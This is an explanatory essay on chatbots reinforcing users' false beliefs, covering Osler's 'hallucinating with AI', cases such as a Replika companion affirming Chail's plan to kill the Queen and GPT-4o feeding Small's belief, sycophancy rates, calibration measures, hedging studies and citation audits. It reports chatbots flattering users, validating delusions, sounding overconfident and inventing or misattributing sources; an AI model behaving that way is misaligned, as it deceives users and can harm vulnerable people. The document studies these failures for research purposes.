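*Hallucinating with AI*, by the philosopher Lucy Osler, focuses more on what a chatbot becomes for someone who thinks with it every day than on what causes the escalation. Osler argues that people can hallucinate with a chatbot when a false belief grows out of their exchange. This adds to the usual picture, in which the chatbot hallucinates at them. She draws on theories of distributed cognition, which hold that tools and other people can be part of how someone thinks. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's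 disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and relies on it to get there, as others would rely on memory.

A notebook can contain a mistake but can't confirm it. A long-married couple recalling a holiday add details to each other's memories and assure each other that this is how it was. Osler thinks a chatbot supplies material as a notebook does and confirms it as a partner does. The comparison also helps to explain why the circular check is so tempting. A husband who was on the holiday can say from his own memory that it rained. A chatbot wasn't there and often has only the user's account, but it still sounds like a second witness.

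Osler says she uses "hallucinate" loosely, and most of her examples concern delusions. It is also debatable whether a belief can literally be spread across a person and a program, and much of what happened to Small makes sense if she simply trusted a bad source. But the theory does suggest what to watch for, since on this view a tool becomes more deeply part of someone's thinking the more they trust it, the easier it is to reach, the longer they use it and the more personal it is. OpenAI made ChatGPT more personal by letting it draw on every past conversation.

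### Illness and prior vulnerability

One of Osler's main examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 spent weeks talking with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot app Replika, about a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains of the Star Wars films. Sarai told him that he was well trained and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Clinicians had diagnosed Chail with delusions and hallucinations, which makes it hard to know how much the chatbot contributed.

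People increasingly describe such cases as "AI psychosis". Brooks uses the term for his own experience, while Small prefers "spiral". It isn't a medical term, and some psychiatric writers who use it, such as Hudon and Stip (2025), mean it only as a descriptive label and don't propose it as a diagnosis. The name implies that the chatbot causes an illness, which the evidence doesn't establish. It may also lead people with no history of illness to think they aren't at risk.

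Small's belief in Aven only partly fits the clinical idea of a delusion, which is a false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it. She kept believing after the missing bench and the empty beach, but stopped after the empty bookshop. ChatGPT also produced an explanation each time the evidence went against her belief. Someone who knew only that she had kept believing might attribute this to her state of mind, but she did so partly because of the conversation.

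Prior vulnerability still seems to matter. One theme of Hudon and Stip's article is the stress-vulnerability model, a long-standing idea in psychiatry that illness appears when stress acts on an existing predisposition. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis often form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so lose chances to try out their beliefs on other people. Two members of Dohnány's team have seen similar patterns in their patients with emerging psychosis or mania. They think a subtler version could affect the wider population, but concede nobody knows how common it is.

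In the Claude data, signs of distortion became more frequent as users' vulnerability increased. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither finding distinguishes people whom a chatbot made worse from people who were already ill and happened to use one.

Nicholls says he didn't go to ChatGPT for role play or companionship, and Small had trained as a crisis counsellor. These facts don't rule out a predisposition, but they make it harder to argue that the problem affects only people who are visibly unwell. A chatbot that recognises the symptoms of a mental health crisis may therefore not be enough. Small remembers much of her experience as "a magical world", and a system looking for distress might have found little before the evening at the beach.

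### Remedies for long conversations

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made GPT-4o more flattering. According to the company, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said it hadn't caught this before launch. ChatGPT still sent Small to the bookshop on 24 May, weeks after the withdrawal. OpenAI didn't retire GPT-4o itself until February 2026.

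GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, according to company figures reported by CBS News. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS that sycophancy is almost impossible to control completely, because chatbots generate their replies by probability. Even a low rate makes a sycophantic reply likely in a long conversation. If 6% of replies are sycophantic and each is independent, the chance of at least one in 50 replies is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. If the feedback loop is real, the replies aren't independent, because one sycophantic reply makes the next more likely.

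Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* recounts a backlash from some users against the less sycophantic GPT-5, after which OpenAI promised to make it warmer. But Dohnány and colleagues describe an experiment in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to validate incorrect beliefs and promote conspiracy theories. A chatbot could presumably be kind to users without agreeing with them, but developers can't easily tell from a thumbs-up whether a user liked the kindness or the agreement.

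Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's usual training signal would discourage the behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts to invite it, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a standard reward model to pick the best answers. The share of harmful answers barely changed. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the result suggests that ordinary training on preferences won't remove the problem. Developers may have to reward something else, such as how users feel about the advice a month later.

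Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. But the potential for distortion rose in its feedback data. Both can be true, partly because users ask for verdicts and accept them with little resistance. The company concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient. Its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, which may catch a dangerous request but can miss a belief that grows in small steps. Monitoring users over time would catch more of these beliefs but would reduce users' privacy.

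OpenAI's later measures include training models to recognise signs of mania, delusion and psychosis, reminding users to take breaks, and strengthening replies in long conversations. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News that many of the bad outcomes have followed prolonged use involving thousands of messages. He suspects that the safeguards begin to fail at that length. He advises users to reset the chatbot's memory, which makes its replies less personal, and to take a break if they start to think it is sentient.

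Resetting the chatbot's memory would remove the earlier story from its context, but a user who already believes in Aven can tell a fresh chatbot all about her. Small still uses chatbots, and forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels herself being drawn in, which depends on her noticing in time. It would also help to show another person contrary evidence, such as a missing bench, before asking the chatbot to explain it.

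Developers' tests don't yet match the problem well. Dohnány and colleagues object that laboratories often use fixed questions and short simulated conversations, while real conversations can last for days. They recommend testing models on simulated patients and measuring how readily the models agree. They also want a public system for reporting harm, like Britain's for the side effects of medicines. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 is a rate per reply, so it can't show how the model behaves after a thousand messages, and the company has released several newer models since. A test closer to Small's experience would run for weeks, let one of the chatbot's predictions fail, and record its next replies. A single honest answer wouldn't be enough to pass, because GPT-4o gave Small one in the car and then went back to promising her Aven.

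## Whether stating uncertainty helps

A chatbot can't avoid every false statement, but it could warn users which statements are likely to be false. If the chatbot had told the woman at the library that it was unsure, she would have had less reason to doubt what she saw. This remedy works only if the model has an internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong, its wording matches that signal, and users respond sensibly to the wording. Researchers have made real progress on the signal, but users' responses have improved much less.

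### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers ten questions, claims 90% confidence in each answer, and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points, so its calibration error is 0.30. When a model states varying levels of confidence, researchers sort its answers into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%. They find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

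expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between each answer's stated confidence and its correctness, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33.

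If the model had claimed 60% confidence in each of its ten answers, its calibration error would have been zero. But this wouldn't have helped a user decide which answers to check, because the stated confidence would have been the same for right and wrong answers. A model with a good estimate of how hard the questions are can match its average confidence to its average accuracy, even if it can't tell which of its answers are right.

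Researchers measure that second ability with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
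|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

One system in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) came close to the middle row. It used a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether its answer is right. The calibration error was fairly good, at 0.10, but the AUC was only 0.55. The Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 the model would have got by claiming 63% confidence every time, since it answered 63% of the questions correctly.

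A chatbot's confidence that the library is open is weak evidence that it is open if the chatbot would be just as confident the morning after a fire had closed it.

### Asking for confidence and comparing answers

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a prompt that asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 meant almost no chance of being correct and 100 meant total certainty. The paper concluded that this number depends more on how committed the model is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct.

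Other studies have also found stated confidence unreliable. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that Xiong and colleagues found models such as GPT-4 overconfident, and that no single way of prompting fixed this across models and subjects. The survey also cites evidence that models' confidence statements partly imitate how people write in the training text. A confidence figure produced that way may reflect how sure people usually sound on a topic.

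Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short trivia answers, they showed the model its own answer and measured the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false". The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models they tested, which means that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one about three times out of four. That is useful but far from perfect.

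A method called semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares repeated answers to the same question. Suppose a user wants to know when the town library opened, and the system generates ten answers. "1931" and "It opened in 1931" have the same meaning, so they belong in one group. The test for this is whether each answer implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the formula is:

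semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × log p)

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers fall into one group, 0.69 if they split evenly between two dates, and 2.30 if they give ten different dates (using natural logarithms). A high value suggests that the model is making up the date. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, in which a model abstained if its two answers disagreed, is a simpler version of the same idea.

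Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduced the computing needed by training a probe to estimate the entropy from the model's internal state while it processes a single answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025) reports that such probes lose only about 10% of the precision.

More seriously, semantic entropy detects only some false answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains that the measure is meant for confabulations, in which a model makes something up. A model that learned an outdated fact can repeat it every time. Ten answers about who governed Venezuela on the morning of the raid could all have named Maduro, giving an entropy of 0 and no warning.

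### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trained a model to report its confidence accurately. Developers often train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani's team subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. If q is the confidence that the model states, the rewards are:

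right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: 0 − q²

A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.27 on average by claiming 90% confidence and 0.36 by claiming 60%. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, which scores p² on average. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Some other penalties cause the same problem even when combined with a reward for being right. Under a common logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.31 if it stated 30% confidence, but 0 if it gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and stated 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed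 1.

The team applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had too little information. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Training and test questions | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC |
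|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, similar questions | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Confidence reward, similar questions | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary reward, other subjects | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Confidence reward, other subjects | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the results in the first row. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on similar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also made the confidence estimates somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

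Some of this improvement carried over to other subjects, where the average error was 0.21. That is less than half the error the ordinary reward produced, but it is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. When the researchers repeated one of these questions, the model sometimes gave several contradictory answers with high confidence in each. If only one of the answers can be right, the confidence levels shouldn't add up to more than 100%.

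Training a model with the confidence reward improved its calibration much more than telling it to think about its uncertainty. Those instructions reduced the ordinarily trained model's calibration error on similar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 without them. A user is therefore unlikely to fix a chatbot's overconfidence by asking it to consider how sure it is.

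*RL-ARC* (2026) has since used the same combination of a correctness reward and a Brier penalty. This approach is more flexible than the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed, because a model can give a doubtful answer and label it as doubtful. But it needs training questions with known answers, and Damani and colleagues tested only short final answers. It is unclear how well the method would work for the long replies that commercial chatbots usually give.

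A long reply may contain twenty claims, nineteen of them true, so a reader can't tell from a single confidence figure which claim to check. Steyvers and colleagues used only multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and leave longer answers as an open question. Experiments with users suggest that marking each claim separately, which seems the obvious solution, can go wrong.

### Putting the signal into words or numbers

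A model that estimates a probability well still has to convey it, and people disagree about what probability words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises half a century of research in which people assigned widely varying numbers to the same words. They were less precise about negative phrases such as "unlikely" than about positive ones. Language models translate these words into numbers much as people do, but a model's prior belief about a statement can distort the number it gives.

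Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable*, which found that reward models gave lower scores to hedged answers, also measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by different phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These figures are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be.

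Numbers look more precise, but people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate, or how closely the reply matched its source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

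A user who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will check the answer less than one who expects such answers to be wrong 15% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated figure can mislead. Explaining what the number means would probably help if the explanation is short enough that people read it.

### How users judge an answer's reliability

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches users. They gave 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

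In the first experiment, which used the models' ordinary explanations, participants' AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Most of the information in that internal confidence didn't reach users. Participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, probably less often than users would expect.

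In the second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them recognise wrong answers. A hedge at the start of a long, detailed reply may therefore have less effect than the same hedge on its own.

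The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the models' internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the cases in which the wording happened to fit the confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and participants were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation based on selected data, and no participant used a system whose wording was consistently reliable.

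It also didn't help participants answer the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't much help someone who has no better answer and can't look one up.

### What users do with a hedge

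In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 participants eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Three groups saw answers from what they believed was an AI search engine, and a fourth group worked without it. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

One of the three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

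| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised participants' overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges raised it less, and that gain could have been chance. Participants agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time when it used first-person hedges, compared with 80.9% when it didn't hedge. But when the AI was wrong, even the people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than those who had no AI.

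Random hedges may have helped by encouraging participants to check answers, even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. On wrong answers that carried no hedge, they also did better than the group that saw no hedges at all (43.6% compared with 33.0%), so the hedges seem to have made them warier of the system as a whole.

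Hedges would probably have helped more if more of them had been on wrong answers. With impersonal hedges, participants were right on 94.8% of questions when the AI was right and didn't hedge, and on 48.0% when it was wrong and hedged. Those rates imply an overall accuracy of about 71% if the AI had hedged on every wrong answer and no right ones. If it had hedged only on right answers, accuracy would have been about 58%. Both estimates assume that participants wouldn't have changed their behaviour as they noticed the pattern.

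Of the 186 participants who saw the hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought the company was protecting itself from blame or had told the system not to give medical advice. Someone who believes a hedge is there for legal protection has little reason to take it as a warning about a particular answer.

### Labels, percentages and highlighted words

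In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested more ways of showing confidence in a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a high- or low-confidence label; a percentage (85% or 30%); a more prominent message about confidence; source icons alone or with cautious or confident wording; or none of these.

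Showing confidence levels had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They initially trusted a chatbot slightly less when it showed percentages than when it showed simple labels, but many of the indicator designs did no better than showing no indicator. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

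The effects may have been weak because people have little reason to study a screenshot carefully when they don't have to act on it. The experiment also measured impressions, while Kim's team measured whether people got the answer right. Some of the low-confidence wording was odd, such as the physics answer's warning of possible "disagreement in the math world" about a school textbook calculation. The results are a good reason to doubt that a label alone will change much, but they don't show that users would ignore a reliable warning about a decision that mattered to them.

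Marking the uncertain parts of an answer can unintentionally increase people's reliance on the AI. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), uncertainty marks on small pieces of text, roughly single words, made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. People who saw marks on the relations between pieces of information clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking the answer themselves.

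### What hedging costs

If a chatbot begins every reply with "I may be wrong", the hedge doesn't help users tell which replies are wrong, and neither does the confidence score of the model that gives 60% every time. Kim's results suggest that such a hedge could still make people more careful at first, but each participant saw only four hedges. Someone who sees thousands a year, mostly on correct answers, has good reason to start ignoring them.

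Users may also like a hedging chatbot less. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system, rating it 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the version without hedges and 3.36 for the impersonal one. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though these did the most to protect users from errors.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that moderate confidence can produce more user trust and satisfaction than high or low confidence. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most when an answer marked as high confidence turned out to be wrong, and they suggest that developers err on the side of caution. But caution protects a company's reputation only when users discover the error, and many users never discover it.

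Stating uncertainty harms users most directly when it makes them doubt correct answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested highlighting of uncertain text on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. According to Warren and colleagues, the highlighting reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. The paper warns that results from one task may not apply to another. In DeVerna's headline experiment, people believed false headlines more when ChatGPT sounded unsure about them.

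In Kim's data, an impersonal hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was right. At those rates, impersonal hedges raise overall accuracy if fewer than about 57% of the hedged answers are right. The first-person hedge lowered accuracy less when the AI was right, and its threshold is about 70%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

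Whether a hedge helps depends on how likely the hedged answer is to be right. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time placed impersonal hedges at random, each hedge would lower users' accuracy by about 9 points on average. If it hedged only answers with, say, a 40% chance of being right, the hedges would help users. Random hedging worked in the experiment because the AI there was wrong half the time.

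### Denials and flattering agreement

Stating uncertainty suits the woman's situation fairly well. The question of whether the library burned has a definite answer, and the chatbot's lack of information about last night is easy to explain. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's tests, models without search often chose "not enough information" for news questions when given that option, so they can at least partly detect when they lack information. If the chatbot warns her, the woman can also walk down the street and check.

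But the chatbot shouldn't express its uncertainty as a percentage. It could answer that the library is open every time it is asked, and it could reasonably estimate a high probability because libraries rarely burn down. She needs to know that this estimate includes no evidence from last night. If the chatbot says "My information ends in September 2024 and I haven't searched", she learns this and can combine it with what she saw. A reply of "I'm 95% sure there was no fire" might persuade her that the chatbot had checked.

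The man with the email is harder to help. Nobody can supply the correct answer about what his colleague was thinking, so developers can't directly use the confidence reward on questions like his. Comparing repeated answers may not work either, because a chatbot that tends to agree with users could agree with him every time. His own certainty could also make the chatbot less accurate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which phrases expressing high certainty in a prompt lowered models' accuracy.

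A hedge also does less to weaken a suspicion the user already had. "I can't be certain, but your instinct is probably right" expresses uncertainty but still confirms what he suspects. To weaken the suspicion, the chatbot would have to stop endorsing it, which means being less sycophantic as well as less overconfident. It could tell him that it has heard only his account and ask where else his colleague might have seen the holiday. That would give him a reason to open the shared calendar, which a confidence figure would not.

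## Whether search and citations help

If a chatbot replies that it has no information about last night, the woman at the library still has no answer. A web search could find one, and links to its sources would let her check it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 suggest that search makes chatbots more accurate on average. Links could protect users from the remaining errors, but only if the linked page supports the claim and somebody reads it.

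### How an answer gets its links

Suppose the woman asks whether the library burned down last night, and the chatbot searches instead of answering from stored knowledge. It first turns her question into a search query. If the query leaves out the town or the date, the results may describe a different fire.

The system then picks some of the pages the search returns. It may pick an outdated article or an unreliable site, and users can't see how it chose. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, draw on "top web results". But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 29.8% of the domains the overviews cited didn't appear on the first page of results for the same search.

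Next, the system copies passages from the chosen pages into the model's input, along with her question. A passage can leave out the sentence that matters, such as a correction at the end of an article. When the model writes its answer, it can also misread a passage, merge reports of two events, or fill a gap from its stored knowledge.

Some systems add links while the model writes, and others look for matching pages afterwards. A model that writes out web addresses can invent them, because addresses follow familiar patterns. Allowing links only to pages the system has opened would prevent this, but the system could still cite a real page for a claim it doesn't support.

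*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, suggests asking whether a source exists, supports the specific claim, and is good enough for the decision at hand. A list of links often shows, at most, that the sources exist.

### Citation precision and recall

Researchers use two measures from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have adequate support. Suppose the chatbot gives the woman an answer with five sentences and four links, A to D:

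| Sentence | Links | What the linked pages contain | Adequate support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1931. | A | The opening date | Yes |
| It holds 40,000 books and closes on Sundays. | B, C | B gives the number of books, C the opening hours | Yes, from B and C together |
| The council repaired its roof in May. | D | A roof repair in another town | No |
| There was no fire last night. | None | | No |
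| The library is open today. | None | | No |

citation precision = 3 supporting links ÷ 4 links = 75%

citation recall = 2 supported sentences ÷ 5 sentences = 40%

Links B and C each support only half of their sentence, but Liu and colleagues count both because together they support all of it. If page C didn't give the opening hours, neither link would count, and precision would fall to 25% and recall to 20%.

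The denial of the fire, which matters most to the woman, has no link. The chatbot could raise its precision to 100% by deleting the sentence about the roof, and the denial would still have no support. Neither measure tests whether a statement is true, so the first sentence would count as supported even if page A gave the wrong year.

Liu and colleagues had people judge answers from four AI search engines in early 2023. The judges counted a sentence as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it was true "according to" the linked pages. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The team attributes this to some systems copying closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but filled the answers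 with irrelevant material.

### How often the links are any good

In February 2025, the Tow Center tested whether eight AI search tools could find the source of a news story (CJR, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*). Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave the tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of these excerpts showed the original article among the first three results.

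The researchers checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and URL. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 linked to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

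The Tow Center tested whether chatbots could locate a known article, so its results don't show how often links support the claims in an ordinary answer. It also ran each query only once, and the companies have since replaced most of the models it tested.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked far more links automatically. Their software tried each link and, if it failed, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classed a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten systems answering research questions, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% seemed to be invented. Rao and colleagues call these estimates conservative, but the method also counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it.

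Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together, they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary chatbots with search. Google's agent accounts for this difference. It averaged 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than six of the eight chatbots. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may link only to pages it has visited, though they couldn't inspect it.

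A chatbot's citation may link to a real source that doesn't support its statement. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, the cited sources didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported.

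An automated system made these judgements. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the system agreed with the consensus of three American doctors 88% of the time. In that version, GPT-4 with search didn't invent web addresses, but nearly half of its answers still contained at least one statement that its references didn't support. Such a statement may be true, but the user can't confirm it from the link.

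Long research reports have similar faults. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) split such reports into single statements and matched each one with its listed sources. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The reports were also highly one-sided on debatable questions. Precision and recall can't detect this, because a report can leave out opposing evidence even when every link supports its sentence.

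In the largest recent audit, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. They split the resulting AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text they could retrieve from the cited pages. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and didn't mention another 7.0%. The researchers' university describes the 11% total as an upper limit (WashU, 2026). The team couldn't fully capture forum posts and videos, and some pages, such as weather forecasts, may have changed before the team saved them.

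Still, only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. This figure is probably too low for the same reasons. But the average overview contained about 13 claims, so even a small error rate per claim affects many overviews.

Xu and colleagues also found that a source's credibility was barely related to whether it supported the claim. The overviews cited sites that were, on average, more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. So choosing better sites wouldn't remove most of the unsupported claims, and readers can't spot those claims from the sites' names.

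The 11% is much better than the figures from 2023 and 2025, but citations may not have improved that much. Trending searches differ from medical questions, and Google chooses which searches get an overview. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches but only 7.5% of political ones.

A much worse figure comes from Zakon.kz's *ИИ-чатботы ошибаются и выдумывают источники* ("AI chatbots make mistakes and invent sources"), which relays a Fox News report. Researchers asked the paid versions of four chatbots 100 questions about immigration, abortion and other contested topics, and asked for sources each time. Only 46% of the 419 links worked and supported the stated conclusion, and 104 led to pages that didn't exist. The article doesn't explain how the researchers judged support or whether the chatbots had searched, so its figures deserve less weight than those from Xu's team.

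Whether a claim counts as supported also depends on what the judges compare it with. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human judges compare the sentences of a research report with notes written by the system's own research agents, under instructions not to open outside pages. This can show whether an error arose while the system was writing the report, but an accurate copy of a mistaken note would pass. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no current benchmark checks the claim, its citation, the source passage and the source's reliability together.

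### What links do to readers

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw no links, one link or five links. Some got links from a search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got links taken at random from other participants' questions.

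Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one link and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so a single link seems to have been enough to raise trust. The links were all added after ChatGPT had written its answer, so even the relevant ones did not inform it.

The paper concludes that links raised trust even when they were random, but its figures support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points. Random links scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, so they raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no links. With this many ratings, a difference that small could be due to chance. The evidence that people trust answers with links slightly more is stronger than the evidence that random links have this effect.

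Participants checked the links on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. Moving the mouse over a link's number, which displayed the web address, counted as checking, so the share of answers for which anyone opened and read a page was probably lower. People checked more often when they had five links. Of those who saw links, 42% checked at least one during the experiment.

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have made them doubtful, but people who already doubted an answer were also more likely to check it, and the experiment can't separate the two. People who checked a random link didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions, perhaps because they didn't notice that the address was unrelated to their question.

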